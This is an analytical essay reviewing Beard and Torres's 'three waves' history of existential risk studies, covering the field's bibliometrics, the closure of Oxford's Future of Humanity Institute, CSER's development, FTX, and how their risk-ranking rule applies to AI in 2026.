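Beard and Torres discuss Bostrom himself in their section on the third wave. In a 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", he argued that some future invention might by default devastate civilisation. It might let small groups kill huge numbers of people, give powerful states an incentive to strike first, or give millions of people an incentive to act in ways that are each slightly harmful. It might also do damage that nobody foresaw. The first three dangers arise from what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition", a world with weak preventive policing, weak global governance and people with all sorts of motives.

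Beard and Torres include Bostrom's classification as a prominent third-wave example, but say that he "clearly retains" the older focus on hazards because he names each type after an imagined technology. That is a little harsh, since he describes a weakness in society and his remedies are changes to policing and government. Cremer and Kemp put the paper in the older tradition because it proposes worldwide surveillance on the basis of thought experiments. The paper seems to combine a third-wave diagnosis with a first-wave method.

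A 2020 paper by Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Sandberg is harder to place in the third wave. They divide protection against extinction into three layers: preventing a disaster, responding before it becomes global, and ensuring that some people survive and recover. If each layer has a one in ten chance of failing when the previous layers have failed, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand, and halving any layer's chance of failure halves the total. This model is useful, but it describes a causal chain that can be interrupted in three places. Cotton-Barratt had also co-written the second wave's definition of existential catastrophe. The paper seems to be in the third wave mainly because it borrows from policy analysis.

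Rees and CSER are easier to fit into the division. Rees is both one of the worried scientists of the prehistory and a co-author of Avin's paper, but people can move between waves. Effective altruists supported CSER early on, but it went on to produce third-wave work, so they did not determine its methods. This is some evidence against the worry that dependence on EA money kept researchers from departing from EA ideas, though one centre is not enough to settle the question.

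### Is the third wave a paradigm?

For Kuhn, scientists who share a paradigm agree on which problems matter and what a good solution looks like. According to Beard and Torres, third-wave researchers disagree about how to classify risks, study them and evaluate outcomes, and they are less precise about definitions. The same four tests distinguish the waves from one another, so the third wave stands out on every test for its lack of agreement.

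Researchers in the third wave share an interest in complex systems and a dislike of the etiological approach. This gives them a recognisable style of research, but Kuhn would probably have said that the field had not yet settled on a paradigm. The term "paradigm" fits the first wave much better, because that wave had a founding paper with its own definition, classification and rule of action.

Beard and Torres are also gentler with the wave they belong to. They end their accounts of the first two waves by explaining how each limited research, but end the third with two lessons for everyone else, that tackling hazards alone can create an illusion of security and that the field needs more disciplines. They criticise details of the third wave, such as Baum and Handoh's unfinished framework, but never the approach as a whole. They also credit Torres with starting serious study of the people who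 might want to destroy the world, though they acknowledge that Leslie and Rees had raised the subject earlier.

One criticism of the third wave is that if everything can interact with everything else, it is hard to say what evidence would count against a framework. Another is that neither Avin's scheme nor Liu's shows a government which risk to spend money on first. The second wave at least tried to answer that question, though its estimates may be poor.

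Beard and Torres also treat population unevenly. They call two 1940s books that warned about population growth "dripping with racial prejudice", yet they report Kuhlemann's warnings about overpopulation without comment. According to Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Kuhlemann traces many global catastrophes to a single root cause, overpopulation. It is strange to find this view in a wave that gave up sorting risks by their main cause.

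Beard and Torres's defence is that they state their allegiance openly, draw the waves only "roughly" and regard them as complementary. Drawing the waves roughly is a fair answer to the hard cases, because categories can be useful even when their boundaries are unclear. But Beard and Torres don't keep to the view that the waves are complementary, since their conclusion calls longtermism and the systems approach "in many ways incompatible".

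Both descriptions are partly right. The methods can be combined, since a better model of how food systems fail would improve the probabilities in an expected value calculation. But some of the ethical views are incompatible. Someone who thinks extinction is bad mostly because of the loss of future generations can't also agree with Kuhlemann that this loss hardly matters.

### One approach, or a longer story

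In their conclusion, Beard and Torres also reduce the present field to two dominant paradigms, and trace longtermism to the "futurist" thinking of the first wave. Their view is then close to that of Cremer and Kemp, who described a single "techno-utopian approach" based on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and a strong form of longtermism. Cremer and Kemp saw no coherent alternative to it. They knew the papers by Avin and Liu, but thought few people used them and pointed out that neither offered a new definition of existential risk.

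As evidence, Beard and Torres counted citations in May 2021. Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 between them, and Liu's had 24. The comparison is imperfect, as they say, because Bostrom's papers had been out for much longer. But even per year since publication, Bostrom's papers averaged about five times as many citations each as Liu's.

The single category makes it easier to see that Bostrom and Ord both define an existential catastrophe by the loss of future value, but harder to explain differences within the group, such as why some effective altruists care most about preventing suffering. It is also hard to refute, because Cremer and Kemp call it an ideal type and accept that few works fit it completely.

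They suggest dividing the field instead into ethical questions (whether extinction would be bad, and which kinds of society are good) and scientific questions (what might cause a global catastrophe, and what might cause extinction). This would deal with some of the hard cases. For example, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's paper is about how to prevent extinction, and a reader can use it without knowing which wave its authors belong to.

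Beard later told the story without dividing it into waves, in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), written with Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* at the time. They follow the Doomsday Clock and the people who tried to turn it back. (They have it moving to three minutes to midnight in 1949, where the earlier history has five.) They include Martin Luther King, who linked nuclear disarmament with racial justice, and the indigenous peoples who resisted nuclear testing and uranium mining on their land. They give a sentence or so to the transhumanists' hope of developing powerful technologies safely, which they say other approaches have since "joined".

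This version gives campaigners and treaties the credit they deserve and is much less centred on Oxford, but it hardly explains why researchers disagree. Beard and Bronson describe several approaches without saying that some of them rest on opposed views about the value of future people.

### What the publications show

Jehn and colleagues tried to map the field from its publications. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk", and found 3,437 documents. They used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents also cite it, so a few famous papers don't dominate the result.

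A computer program sorted the documents into clusters. The researchers read through them and threw out those on unrelated subjects, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to one patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters:

- foundations
- artificial intelligence
- climate change
- governance
- pandemics
- transhumanism
- global resilience and food security
- risk management and mitigation
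- reasoning and risk
- emerging biotechnologies

The number of documents published each year grew from about 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, with a dip in 2020 that may be due to COVID-19. Foundations and governance were the most prominent subjects before 2010. Each subject's share has been fairly stable since then, although governance has shrunk and the food cluster appeared in 2015. About a quarter of each year's publications are on AI, and slightly fewer are on climate change.

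Some of this supports Beard and Torres. The field did begin with a narrow, mainly philosophical literature and branch out. Kuhlemann's complaint has also held up, since Jehn and colleagues found surprisingly little research on ecosystem collapse. But there is no sign that a third wave changed what people study. The foundations cluster includes Bostrom's 2002 paper as well as those by Baum and Handoh and by Avin, so the first and third waves draw on much the same literature.

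None of this refutes the division. The clusters reflect topics and references, not values, and two people can cite Bostrom on AI while disagreeing completely about the future. Researchers can also change their methods without changing subject, so the field's approach could have changed even though the proportions stayed stable.

The search also missed work that uses neither phrase, and most research on nuclear war belongs to an older, separate literature. It left out posts on the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum, which probably makes AI and the second wave look smaller than they are. About half of the documents, including *Democratising Risk*, shared too few references with the rest to be clustered. The yearly totals still include some irrelevant papers, though a separate, hand-checked collection shows similar growth.

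The researchers who mapped the field are also part of it. Three of the nine, including Kemp, work at CSER, and two work at a charity that produces much of the research on food after disasters. Open Philanthropy funded the study. The researchers published their data and code, so others can check the counts, but they chose which clusters to keep and what to call them.

### Who does the research

Beard and Torres describe the field as overwhelmingly white, male, able-bodied and English-speaking, and concentrated in rich universities in the United States, Britain and Scandinavia. They say they partly fit this description themselves. In their view, such a group is badly placed to speak for humanity, and people whose ancestors suffered colonisation may dislike talk of colonising the universe.

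Jehn and colleagues' figures support the parts of this that they could measure. About 75% of authors are men, judging by first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of publications. Germany, Australia and Canada come next, not Scandinavia. The study has no figures on race, class or disability.

Beard and Torres saw early signs that the field was becoming more diverse and hoped that this would change how people in it think. They cite a reanalysis of 40 studies in which men preferred utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas more than women did, and suggest that a field with more women might rely less on "plugging numbers into decision-theoretic algorithms". But average differences between men and women are weak evidence about the few who choose to work on extinction.

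The publication data don't show the connection Beard and Torres hoped for. The food and resilience cluster is among the closest to the third wave in spirit, since it is largely about how a vulnerable system would cope with a shock, but about 85% of its authors are men, the highest share of any cluster. Only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters have close to equal numbers of men and women. Jehn and colleagues give a single figure for the whole period, so their study can't show whether the field has become more diverse since Beard and Torres wrote.

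## What happened after 2020: FHI, CSER and the paper's forecasts

FHI was near its largest when Beard and Torres posted their history. It had about 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2018 Open Philanthropy had granted it £13.3 million, part of what was then the largest donation ever made to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which the institute belonged. FHI had closed by the time the history came out as a book chapter in September 2024.

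### How FHI ended

According to a notice on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, the faculty stopped it from raising money and hiring in 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the contracts of its remaining staff. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

In the institute's last report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI once needed 308 emails to get a small grant paid into its account after the funder and the university had approved it. During the freeze, FHI lost lead researchers and many younger ones, and much of the £13.3 million went unspent. Its largest team left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's rules and became the Centre for the Governance of AI.

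Sandberg worked at FHI from 2006 and says his account is not unbiased, but he admits to failures on FHI's side. FHI put too little effort into university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept an informal structure after it had grown too big for one.

The journalist Tom Ough reported harsher versions of the same complaints in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who became CSER's founding executive director, had written that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021 with a letter telling Bostrom that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The philosophers valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world and mostly hired non-philosophers to find them. Bostrom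 told Ough that the faculty had "a very different cultural mindset", and that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

Oxford has said very little about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom says the university told him the reason was that it didn't have the capacity to manage the institute. Other accounts broadly agree that the faculty found FHI very hard to run, but they disagree about whose fault that was.

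The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) also worked on the long-term future, belonged to the same faculty and outlasted FHI by more than a year, which is some evidence that the faculty was not objecting to longtermism itself. Ough calls GPI "less zany" and "more academically legible".

### The 1996 email

In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. He had learned that Torres had found the email and that it was about to become public. In it he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. Oxford suspended Bostrom and investigated. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

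The email can't explain the freeze, which had begun more than two years earlier. It could have influenced the decision not to renew contracts, which came a few months after the investigation, but the university told Bostrom that it hadn't. It probably made it harder to save the institute. FHI's senior staff had been considering options such as appointing a chief executive, leaving the university or moving to the physics faculty. For seven months Bostrom was not allowed to contact them, and staff told Ough that the university would discuss FHI's future only with its director. Sandberg leaves the email and the suspension out of his account of the final years, which makes the faculty look like the only cause of the trouble.

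### What outlived the institute

Bostrom resigned from Oxford after the closure, according to The Guardian's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. According to FHI's closing notice, leading AI companies, government agencies, nonprofits and academic centres now study the institute's subjects, which had once struggled to survive at the edge of one philosophy department. Jan Leike, for example, went from FHI to leading the work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend) at OpenAI, and then to Anthropic. Ord works on AI governance elsewhere at Oxford.

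A wave in Beard and Torres's sense can survive the loss of its best-known institute. The first wave's list of problems spread more widely than its goals, and people could find the problems interesting without sharing those goals. An engineer at an AI company, for example, can try to make a model safe without being a total utilitarian or hoping for 10⁴⁶ posthumans.

FHI's history also doesn't fit the waves neatly. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities, as one would expect of a transhumanist institute. But by 2010 its researchers were winding this work down because they thought catastrophic risks and AI would matter more. A few years later FHI worked with the insurer Amlin on whether insurance companies could all fail together because they relied on the same imperfect models of catastrophe. This is clearly a third-wave question, and FHI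 was studying it before most of the papers that Beard and Torres put in the third wave were published. The example carries limited weight, though, because Amlin was paying and Sandberg says the work was "not a natural fit".

### CSER becomes part of its university

CSER, the centre most closely identified with the third wave, survived, though for a time its position was not very secure either. In 2023 it appointed the historian Matthew Connelly as director. It still relied on a funder with roots in the second wave. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that effective altruists had supported early on, funded the full five-year post, according to the institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023).

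The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER new Director* (2023) mentions Connelly's book *Fatal Misconception*, a critical history of the movement to stop the "population explosion". Kuhlemann, by contrast, had warned of overpopulation. Third-wave researchers evidently disagree about which dangers are real as well as how to study them.

Connelly left for Columbia University after about a year and a half. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk advertised for a successor in *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), offering an initial term of one year. Whether the post became permanent would depend on the success of a new master's course in global risk and resilience. The political scientist S. M. Amadae, who studies nuclear war, took over in March 2025, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae*. Around the same time, the investor Carl Feinberg gave several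 million dollars to endow a professorship of global risk at the centre. Rees calls the gift "a step towards establishing CSER as a permanent feature of the University" in the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation*.

Universities know how to support a master's course and an endowed chair. Bostrom had tried to protect his researchers from teaching and administration, which gave them a great deal of freedom but also meant that the faculty had little use for them. The contrast between the two institutes has more to do with how they were managed than with the waves the paper describes. Nothing in the systems approach makes it easier to get on with a university, except perhaps the need to work with other departments.

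CSER has also returned to some of the field's oldest concerns. In May 2026 it launched a free textbook and course on nuclear weapons for ordinary citizens, the same public that the scientists behind the Doomsday Clock had wanted to inform. Earlier that year, the *Bulletin* had set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been.

### FTX and the money

Beard and Torres thought that money might be EA's most significant contribution to the field. For a few months in 2022, far more of it seemed to be coming. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who had become a billionaire through his cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was planning huge gifts to longtermist projects, and many people, including FHI staff, travelled to his base in the Bahamas. FTX collapsed later that year, and it emerged that Bankman-Fried had swindled its customers. The collapse ended hopes of his gifts and damaged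 the reputation of everyone linked to him, including FHI.

FTX's collapse probably did not cause FHI's closure, however. The freeze was two years old by then, and FHI could not hire people or spend the grants it already had, so lack of money was not its main problem. EA funding for Oxford also continued. Open Philanthropy recommended grants of £2,395,000 to GPI after February 2023, following an earlier one of £2,065,000. It is unclear how much the field as a whole lost, because pledges that never became grants are hard to count.

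The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, announcing the closure on its website without giving a reason. Beard and Torres had called it an especially notable product of effective altruism, so within five years of their preprint, Oxford had lost both institutes most closely associated with the first two waves.

Beard and Torres also worried that researchers might keep quiet for fear of losing EA money. GPI's list of publications is useful evidence on this, because it includes papers by Thorstad, who was on its staff, arguing against the astronomical value of reducing existential risk. He and Greaves were also among the editors of *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press, 2025). So at least one institute that depended on EA money was willing to employ a persistent critic of the main argument for longtermism, though other people may still have held back, especially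 those without an academic post.

Beard and Torres wrote that it "remains to be seen whether longtermism has intellectual staying power". A collection from a major university press suggests that it has some, at least among philosophers, but longtermism has fared less well with institutions.

### Attention came, but partly for another reason

Beard and Torres ended their history with some forecasts, which they called "rough-hewn". They were nearly certain that existential risk would become better known to scholars and the public, "if only because of" increasingly frequent disasters, including extreme weather, wildfires, pandemics, nuclear standoffs, cyberterrorism and economic collapse. They expected journalists covering such events to consult experts who had come across the idea of existential risk, and they thought movements like Extinction Rebellion would also help spread the idea.

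Beard and Torres's forecast was right, though it was not difficult to make in the year that COVID-19 spread around the world. Some of the attention came in the way they expected. Sandberg says the pandemic made global risks "far more salient to decision-makers". FHI researchers contributed to a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, and in 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord's book at the United Nations.

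Beard and Torres's list leaves out AI, partly because it is a list of disasters and AI hadn't caused one. Superintelligence does appear in the paper's next paragraph, among the risks that had already moved from science fiction into research. But they overlooked another way for a risk to become famous, where the technology improves so visibly that people worry before anything terrible happens. The Future of Life Institute's summary of CSER's work in 2022 already describes AI as "finally arriving on the political agenda", though no catastrophe had put it there.

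Much of the new attention was hostile. Price (2023) discusses a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who compared belief in it to a religion. Existential risk studies became well known but stayed controversial. Beard and Torres had watched the subject go from "crazy and outlandish" to respectable in five years and seem to have expected its reputation to keep improving.

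Beard and Torres also forecast that new risks could appear, either because people create them or because scientists notice existing dangers. They give supervolcanoes as an example of the second kind, which researchers had recognised only in the previous 25 years. One possible new risk since then is the treatment of "digital minds", AI systems that might be able to suffer. FHI began a programme on the subject in its final years, and GPI published several papers on it. If people built and mistreated enormous numbers of such minds, the result would be an s-risk, as some effective altruists had already defined the term. However, Beard and Torres wrote only that new risks "could" appear, so their forecast would have been hard to prove wrong.

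### A rule for ranking risks

The forecast's neglect of AI is related to a rule that Beard and Torres recommend for deciding which risks matter most. They think that "importance", as effective altruists use it, depends too much on a particular set of values, and suggest replacing it with three properties:

- **Significance** is how much of the world, and how many generations, a risk would affect.
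- **Urgency** is how soon the risk is likely to become real. Climate change is happening now, while self-replicating nanobots are probably decades away, so climate change is more urgent.
- **Ineluctability** is how unavoidable the risk is on civilisation's present course. A danger that people will almost certainly have to overcome in order to survive comes before one that may never arise.

They conclude that environmental and political problems deserve more attention than risks that are neglected and tractable but also "further off, speculative and avoidable". They don't name AI here, but many people saw it that way in 2020.

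The rule is less neutral than Beard and Torres suggest. Ranking a risk higher because it would affect many generations is a value judgement that longtermists would readily accept. Beard and Torres also say the rule helps with "quantifying" importance, but they give no scales for the three properties and no way to combine them, so it is unclear what someone should do about a risk that is very significant and fairly urgent, but avoidable.

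### Applying the rule to AI in 2026

The significance of AI has not changed much since 2020. If people permanently lost control of very capable AI systems, every country and every later generation would suffer.

Its urgency has changed a great deal. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

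AI researchers write software, so a model that can do a day's programming has the abilities that would let AI speed up its own development. Such a model is not itself a catastrophe, and METR's measurements can't be used to predict when one would happen. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out his call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control. His warning is a political judgement, not a measurement, but it would still be odd to go on describing the risk as "further off".

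Ineluctability is the difficult part because the word can mean two things. If it means that governments will have to deal with a danger, AI clearly qualifies, and Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an agreement. If it means that nobody can prevent the danger from arising, AI may not qualify, since people could decide not to build the most dangerous systems. Beard and Torres asked why humanity shouldn't be able to stop research that would end in doom. Strangely, under the second meaning, a dangerous technology ranks lower the more confident someone is that governments could stop it, even if no government is trying to.

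On the more natural reading, AI now ranks near the top. A rule that takes account of timing should give new answers as things change, so the new ranking doesn't refute the rule. It does suggest that following the rule can leave people unprepared. FHI hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when the danger was remote and speculative. If everyone had waited until AI was urgent, fewer people would have known anything about it. Sandberg draws a similar lesson from FHI's history, that it is worth working on subjects "before they become cool".

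Early bets can also be wrong. In 2002, Bostrom tentatively ranked nanotechnology first among the causes of sudden extinction, but self-replicating nanobots have not appeared. Beard and Torres's rule worked well in that case. It would probably be sensible to direct most effort to urgent risks and keep some for distant risks that would take a long time to prepare for.

### The third wave's reply

A third-wave researcher could object that AI shouldn't be treated as a single risk to be ranked against political ones. Beard and Torres noted that researchers had begun to study "medium-term" dangers from the way increasingly powerful AI interacts with society, including its deliberate misuse. Amadae gives an example in the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines, here's what you need to know*. Leaders who have about 15 minutes to respond to a nuclear alert might defer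 to an AI system, and some of these systems tend to favour rapid escalation. This danger doesn't require the AI to be superintelligent or to escape anyone's control. In the terms of disaster studies, the vulnerability is a chain of command that gives leaders hardly any time to think.

This is a good argument for studying more of the ways AI could cause harm, but not for giving AI a low priority, because it adds new dangers to the older worry about control without removing any. The argument also makes it hard to contrast political problems with speculative technology. Burnham's proposal is about international agreements, outside checks and incident reporting, the kind of institutions third-wave researchers think about, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky made the fear behind it famous.

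### Where the authors went

Torres became one of longtermism's best-known opponents. Ough describes Torres as "a longtermist-turned-critic", and the chapter cites a 2021 essay in the magazine *Aeon* in which Torres called longtermism the world's most dangerous secular credo. After Bostrom's 1996 email came out, Torres and other critics treated it, together with his apology, as evidence that eugenics lay behind longtermism. The email is relevant to how people judge Bostrom, but it is much weaker evidence about longtermism, which also owes a lot to Parfit and whose arguments don't depend on what Bostrom believed at 23. In their history, Beard and Torres had instead traced the field's biases to large social systems and said that they meant no "personal attack on anyone".

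Beard stayed at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where the Centre for Science and Policy lists Beard as academic programme manager. In 2023, Beard, Rees and colleagues published an introduction to the field, *The Era of Global Risk*, which kept the name "existential risk studies". Torres had been publicly attacking longtermism for three years when Beard republished the history in 2024, but the history's conclusion still said that longtermism and the systems approach both "offer valuable insights".
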